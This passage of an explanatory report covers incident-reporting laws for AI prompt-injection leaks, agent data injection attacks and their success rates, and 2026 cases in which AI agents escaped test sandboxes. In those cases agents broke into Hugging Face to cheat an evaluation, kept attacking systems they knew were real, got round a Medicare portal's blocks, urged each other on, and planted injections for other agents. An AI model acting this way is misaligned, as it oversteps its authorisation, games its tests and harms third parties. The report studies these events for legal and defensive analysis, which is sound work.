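The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement gave August 2026 as the start of this duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, but the article has no high-risk systems to cover until the classification rules apply. Even then, systems already on the market will generally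 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

An assistant that summarises a hospital's mail isn't high-risk. The recruiter's screening software in David C's example probably will be, because the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. But a hidden line in a CV that gets one applicant approved would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as unlawful discrimination against other applicants.

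The 2026 regulation also changed who receives some of these reports. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, its reports will usually go to the Commission's AI Office, which will pass the information to a national authority. For other systems, reports go directly to a national authority, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Makers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It covers models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The makers must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". Under the Commission's voluntary code of practice, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving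 their model within five days, and serious harm to fundamental rights within 15.

The model's maker has five days to report the hospital leak if it is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, but 15 if it is only a violation of the patients' rights. The maker could also argue that the model played too small a part in the leak to require a report, since the assistant's developer let it forward files without approval. Injections like this one are hard to classify under the code because its examples of cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), mostly concern attacks on the model itself.

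### Patients, investors and infrastructure in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but a federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers the hospital. Under its breach rule, an impermissible disclosure of unsecured patient information is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must tell the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Because the breach affects at least 500 people, the hospital must tell the federal health department within the same period. It must also tell the news media if more than 500 of the patients live in one state. If the breach affected 40 patients, the hospital could wait until after the end of the year to tell the department.

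All 50 states also have breach notification laws. These usually apply when someone without permission acquires certain personal information about a state's residents, such as a name together with a bank account number and its access code. California's law also covers medical information. Since January 2026, it has required organisations to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, with some exceptions. They must send the attorney general a copy of the notice if it goes to more than 500 Californians. New York's law also applies when someone accesses the information without permission but doesn't acquire it, and it too sets a 30-day limit. A vendor that only holds the data generally has to tell the organisation that owns it. Some states relax their requirements for hospitals that comply with HIPAA.

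If a company listed on a stock exchange owns the hospital, the company may have to inform investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule, in force since December 2023, requires companies to publish the main facts of a "material" cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A leak affecting 600 patients is unlikely to meet that test at a large hospital chain, though it might if it revealed a fault in the assistant at every hospital in the chain.

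The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's systems that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability. The SEC said when it adopted the rule that an accidental event could qualify. So a company may have to tell investors about an assistant that malfunctions as well as one that an outsider tricks.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require certain organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties don't bind anyone until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and later moved its target date for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The proposal would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, and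 it counts a "substantial loss of confidentiality" as a substantial incident, though the loss of one spreadsheet may not qualify. It also covers unauthorised access that results from the compromise of a supplier. That might describe an attack through a vendor's assistant, depending on whether an injection legally counts as compromising the vendor or only as misusing its product.

### State laws on frontier models

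California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The hospital leak isn't a critical safety incident under the law. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

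That definition does list "cyberattack" among the things a model might do without meaningful human oversight. If an injected instruction made agents attack hospital networks on a large scale, the developer's lawyers might have to decide whether the attacker's instruction counted as human oversight. Counting it would be odd, because the developer would then have less to report when a criminal was directing the agents.

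New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it also focuses on catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act wouldn't cover the hospital leak either.

### The hospital leak under each rule

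The table is current as of December 2026. The European rows apply to a hospital in the EU, and the American rows to one in the United States.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Data on 600 patients taken | Attempt failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Hospital to data protection authority and patients | Authority within 72 hours, patients without undue delay | No report |
| NIS2 | Hospital to CSIRT or other national authority | Probably, at 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Voluntary, as a near miss |
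| Cyber Resilience Act | Assistant's developer to CSIRT and ENISA | If the product is in scope, at 24 hours and 72 hours, then a final report | No report |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | System's provider to national authority or AI Office | No report, since the assistant isn't high-risk | No report |
| AI Act, largest models | Model's maker to AI Office | Possibly, without undue delay | No report |
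| HIPAA | Hospital to patients, health department and possibly media | Within 60 days | No report |
| State breach laws | Hospital to residents and often the attorney general | Usually, within 30 days in California and New York | No report |
| SEC rule | Listed owner to investors | Only if material, within four business days of that decision | No report |
| CIRCIA | Hospital to CISA | Within 72 hours if the loss is substantial, once a final rule applies | No report |
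| SB 53 | Frontier developer to California's emergency office | No report | No report |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to New York's new office | No report | No report |

In a harder case, between the two versions, the assistant obeys the note and prepares the email, but the administrator refuses to approve it. The attacker has taken control of the model, but no data was disclosed, so the hospital has nothing to report under the GDPR. The developer probably has no exploited vulnerability to report, because the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals describe active exploitation as a security breach affecting users or other people. Yet the developer has learned that the model follows strangers' instructions and that only the administrator's refusal prevented a leak, which is more useful for other developers to know than much of what the law requires companies to report.

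### Reported several times or not at all

In Europe, the successful attack could trigger reports to three authorities. The hospital would notify the data protection authority under the GDPR and a cybersecurity authority under NIS2, and the developer would notify a CSIRT under the Cyber Resilience Act. The developer would also have to inform affected customers, and the hospital would have to inform its patients. The Cyber Resilience Act's single platform lets the developer avoid notifying several countries separately, but it doesn't replace the hospital's reports under the other laws.

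Orrick notes that the Commission wants companies to interpret "becoming aware" consistently across the three laws, so a company subject to more than one should count its reporting deadlines from the same moment. The hospital and the developer may still learn of the leak on different days and describe it differently, with the hospital calling it a data breach and the developer blaming a known limitation of language models. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their procedures so that one event doesn't lead to inconsistent notifications.

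The Commission proposed a broader simplification in November 2025. Companies would submit reports under several EU laws through one entry point. Under the GDPR, they would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. A leak of diagnoses would probably still have to be reported, but many leaks of ordinary correspondence would not.

EU rules already limit some duplicate reporting. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that financial companies, which must report major technology incidents under their own EU rules, will need to file an additional AI Act report only if an incident involves fundamental rights.

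Other losses may require no report. One example is the design firm with six employees, whose assistant leaks its clients' plans. If the plans contain no personal data, neither the GDPR nor the usual American breach laws apply. The firm is too small for NIS2 in most circumstances and isn't listed on a stock exchange. If it uses the assistant only through a website, the developer may have no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act. The firm's contracts might require it to tell its clients, but there may be no requirement for anyone to tell an authority, even though the theft could ruin the firm.

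An authority is even less likely to hear about the summary that leaves out the bank's fraud warning. Nobody has disclosed any data, and the user may not discover the omission until money is missing. Even then, she would probably report the loss to her bank as fraud, and the bank would have no reason to ask whether an AI system had read her mail.

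## Harm without an injected instruction

The stranger in the email case succeeds only if the model obeys an order from the wrong person. An attacker whose orders the model refuses may still be able to deceive it, so that it carries out the user's own request using false information. An AI agent can also break into a computer when no outsider has sent it anything.

### False data instead of false orders

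Suppose someone at the design firm tells her AI assistant to send the latest plans to the address her colleague Alice gives in today's email. A stranger sends an email that looks to a language model like two emails, the second from Alice. The assistant sends the plans to the address in the fake second email. It has done the task the user set, and the stranger's email contained no instruction to ignore her.

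Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide what an agent reads into three parts. The instructions, I, come from the developer and the user. The trusted data, T, are facts that software supplies, such as the sender's address on an email or the number that identifies a button on a web page. The untrusted data, U, are whatever outsiders can write, such as the body of the email. An attacker can add text, A, only to the untrusted part. When an attacker injects an instruction, the model responds almost as if the text had been among its instructions:

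model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the text had been among the trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The forgery imitates the punctuation and labels that software uses to mark off each piece of data. An ordinary program reads these by strict rules, but a model interprets them loosely, so an imperfect imitation can work.

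Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on real products. In one, a planted product review got three web agents (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) to click "Buy Now" when they were only trying to read more reviews. In another, three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) mistook a stranger's GitHub comment for one from the project's maintainer and ran the command it recommended. The same coding agents also merged malicious code because they accepted a forged record of a code inspection that never took place.

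Asking the user for approval didn't prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without stating which button. The coding agents gave reasons for their actions, but the reasons were based on the forged facts, so a careful user could easily have approved the actions.

Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the forgeries succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in web page data. Choi and colleagues also tested defences built for agents. Injected instructions got past these at most 0.7% of the time, and forged data up to 50%. Most of the defences try to keep outside text from acting as an order, but forged data can work without acting as one. The Hacker News reports that the models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the rates may differ for the companies' current models.

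OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser resisted the "Buy Now" attack because it gives each part of a page a random identifier that an attacker can't guess. A similar defense, which adds random tags to the names of data fields, only cut the success rate from about 49% to 29%. One system that tracks the origin of every piece of data stopped the attacks completely, but agents using it finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the problem. Choi told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any fix. There is no public report of anyone using the attack technique outside research.

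Choi and colleagues classify agent data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection, since the attacker and the route are the same. If prompt injection means getting a model to follow someone's instructions, the term fits the "Buy Now" attack poorly, because the review contains no instructions. It fits the GitHub attack somewhat better, because the comment recommends a command, although the agent runs it only because the user asked for the maintainer's fix. Among MITRE's weaknesses, CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data) describes the flaw better than CWE-1427 does.

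One sensible rule is to count a lie told to an agent as a security problem only if the attacker has counterfeited something the software is supposed to guarantee. If a supplier inflates the total on an invoice and the assistant pays it, the supplier may have committed fraud, but a human bookkeeper could have made the same mistake. The stranger who forges Alice's address does create a security problem under this rule, because the model was misled about the sender even though the mail service had recorded the true one.

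### The "confused environment" case

Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code in August 2026 was also hard to name. Willison first described it as prompt injection, but added a correction three days later after a reader, hyperpape, pointed out that the model never followed malicious instructions from the attacker's website. Claude Code had downloaded and unpacked an archive, then run some ordinary-looking code. That code loaded a file from the archive instead of a standard component with the same name, and so ran the attacker's program. Willison now calls this a "confused environment attack" because the exploit came from the agent's environment.

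This kind of flaw is older than language models. The Johnson Controls installer that vuln.today lists under prompt injection has a similar one.

The new label is better because it suggests a different fix. A model that ignored every instruction in outside text could still have run the same code. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. In a few runs, the model noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but Claude Code's automatic approval system blocked the command.

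Earlier that month, Willison had imagined a case that falls between the two labels. The setup notes for a software package include an instruction to run a helper program before testing, and the helper steals developers' data. The agent follows an instruction written by the attacker, but following setup notes is part of the job its user gave it, and a human programmer might well do the same.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

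In the cases described so far, an attacker planted the instructions. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a break-in that no person had ordered.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an "intrusion" by an autonomous AI agent system that had reached internal datasets and credentials. The company reported the intrusion to the police but didn't know who was responsible. It thought the "attacker" might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one.

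The models were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been measuring their hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

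Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI connected the two events only after learning this.

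*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), gives the widely repeated figure of about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face's own reconstruction covers a longer period. The forum user skybrian quotes it in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, giving about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

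The break-in didn't improve the models' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

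One exchange on the message board resembled prompt injection, except that another agent wrote the text. An agent had paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when a second agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Later that month, in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 hid a prompt injection in a GitHub issue to target other people's coding agents. So an AI agent can write an injected instruction, and the people running that agent may not have wanted it written.

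### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access open, and the models treated real computers as part of the exercise.

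The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had considered that this might be a real attack, but reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation.
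- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The Medicare breach happened on 18 June, before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only afterwards, while searching its records for misbehaviour. Information Age reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server.

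The damage was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the case is more worrying in one respect. The Medicare agent was only looking up public spending on medicines when it got around the portal's blocks, whereas in the July disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic had asked their models to hack something, if only as an exercise.

### What the parties called these events

Hugging Face used the words "intrusion" and "attacker" before it knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August. Its technical report uses the term "computer network exploitation" but also describes the models' actions as unintended. Willison settled on the term "accidental attack".

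Hugging Face's later analysis still described the incident as an attack, but was more precise about the motive. It concluded that the agent saw the whole intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Adrien Carreira, who worked on the analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

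Anthropic called the events "incidents" and "unauthorized access", and judged them closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software around the model, and alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intends. That judgement is fair for the research model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. The OECD's monitor cites the unauthorised access to explain its label in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026).

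Australia's government used the strongest language. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official release about "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", though he called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

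The victims mostly described what had happened to their computers, while the developers mostly described what had gone wrong in their tests. These descriptions are compatible, since nobody disputes that the agents entered systems without permission. "Rogue" is the least useful word because it suggests that an agent has turned against its developer. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were mostly pursuing a test result in ways their developers had not authorised.

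### Whether the developer has committed a crime

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face this way would have committed a crime. Prosecutors can't charge a model, so they would have to show that the developer or its staff committed an offence. That is difficult under the CFAA because its main hacking offences require someone to intend the access or the damage.

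Cohen and colleagues, of the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that subsection (a)(5)(B) might apply. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world.

However, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, which would be hard to prove because OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet. The prosecution would also have to prove damage, which doesn't include merely copying files. Hugging Face could probably show some harm to the integrity of its systems, since it had to rebuild compromised machines.

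Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which software did more than its owner wanted. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021, a court found that a claimant had adequately alleged intent by Porsche, whose remote software update caused unintended damage. A prosecutor could use both cases to show that an offender need not direct every step. But Morris released his program to spread to other computers and Porsche meant to send its update to the car, whereas OpenAI did not mean its models to reach Hugging Face.

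The Ninth Circuit's description of an AI assistant as a tool, in the Amazon case, doesn't remove this obstacle either. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so if they were tools, they were OpenAI's. But that wouldn't mean OpenAI intended what they did, even if it was reckless in how it ran them.

A prosecutor could try to establish knowledge through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would confirm a crime. Alston & Bird also thinks that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could affect the analysis, and OpenAI had several warnings, according to its technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route into other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.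 The agents' activity knocked the server offline on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's strongest defense is that it had removed credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about before resuming, and that the agents then found another flaw. It also reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered. The record supports an argument that OpenAI was careless, and perhaps reckless, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone at the company intended or knew about a break-in at Hugging Face.

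The case against Anthropic would be weaker still, because neither the company nor its partner knew the internet connection was open, and recklessness normally means knowingly taking a risk. The affected organisations might do better with an ordinary negligence claim. In California, a defendant generally can't escape civil liability solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Both law firms advise companies to keep records of how they test agents and which safeguards they rely on. These records could show that a company took reasonable care, but they could also show that it knew about the risk, so they would help only a company that acted sensibly on what it knew.

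No court has decided whether the CFAA applies to a developer in this position. Senators Hawley and Murphy's proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would make the question easier to answer, because it focuses on people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

Australia is considering a similar change. Marles had said the Medicare breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The legal position is less certain than the article suggests, because conduct can be unlawful even if nobody reports it.

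In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One is to consider an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Prosecutors could then presumably focus on the company's precautions rather than on whether it intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The government also plans a regulator and mandatory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that reporting breaches by their agents was currently voluntary and said they would welcome a duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

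### An adversary, a breach or a failure of the product

The table applies three possible tests to these cases and gives the view that fits each one best. "Adversary" means a person who wanted the harm.

| Case | Adversary? | Breach? | Failure of the product? | Best view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated invoice | Yes | No | Arguably | None, since it is ordinary fraud |
| Forged sender or button | Yes | Yes, if the agent acts on it | Yes | Cyber attack |
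| Claude Code and the planted file | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the user could have isolated the agent | Cyber attack |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes, though the main model was never for sale | Product defect, in a loose sense |
| Anthropic's tests | No | Yes | Yes, mostly in the test set-up | Product defect, in a loose sense |
| Medicare portal | No | Yes | Yes | Product defect, in a loose sense |

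The misuse view does not describe any of these cases. Hugging Face first guessed that somebody had jailbroken a model or chosen an unrestricted one to attack the company, but the "user" turned out to be a developer running a test.

Thacker's view that injection is only a way to deliver an attack leads to good practical advice about the forged button, because random identifiers stop that attack without changing the model. The view also fits the planted file if "delivery" includes files as well as prompts. It doesn't help with the Medicare portal, where no outsider delivered anything.

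Of the four views, the product-defect view best fits the three cases without an adversary, but the law behind it is a poor match. The European directive covers only products that companies have put on the market or into service, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face was also not using the models that broke into it. Hoffmann's categories of AI failure and failure of human oversight describe these cases better than any of the four views does.

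It makes sense to require an adversary before calling something an "attack", because an attack is something a person tries to do, but whether a security incident has happened should not depend on one. By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, cancelled credentials and rebuilt machines, and it needed to do this whether or not anyone had wanted the break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods were not.

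Product failure is too broad a test, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice has also failed. Establishing that a product failed can also take a long investigation, as it did at OpenAI, while the victim has to respond immediately.

A breach is therefore the best test for a security incident. It covers the forged sender, the planted file and all three break-ins, but not the inflated invoice, which is a matter for fraud law. It also covers accidents, such as an employee emailing patient records to the wrong person, so a breach alone doesn't justify calling something a cyber attack. The Medicare case was a security breach but not an attack, unless a later investigation finds that somebody wanted the agent to break in.
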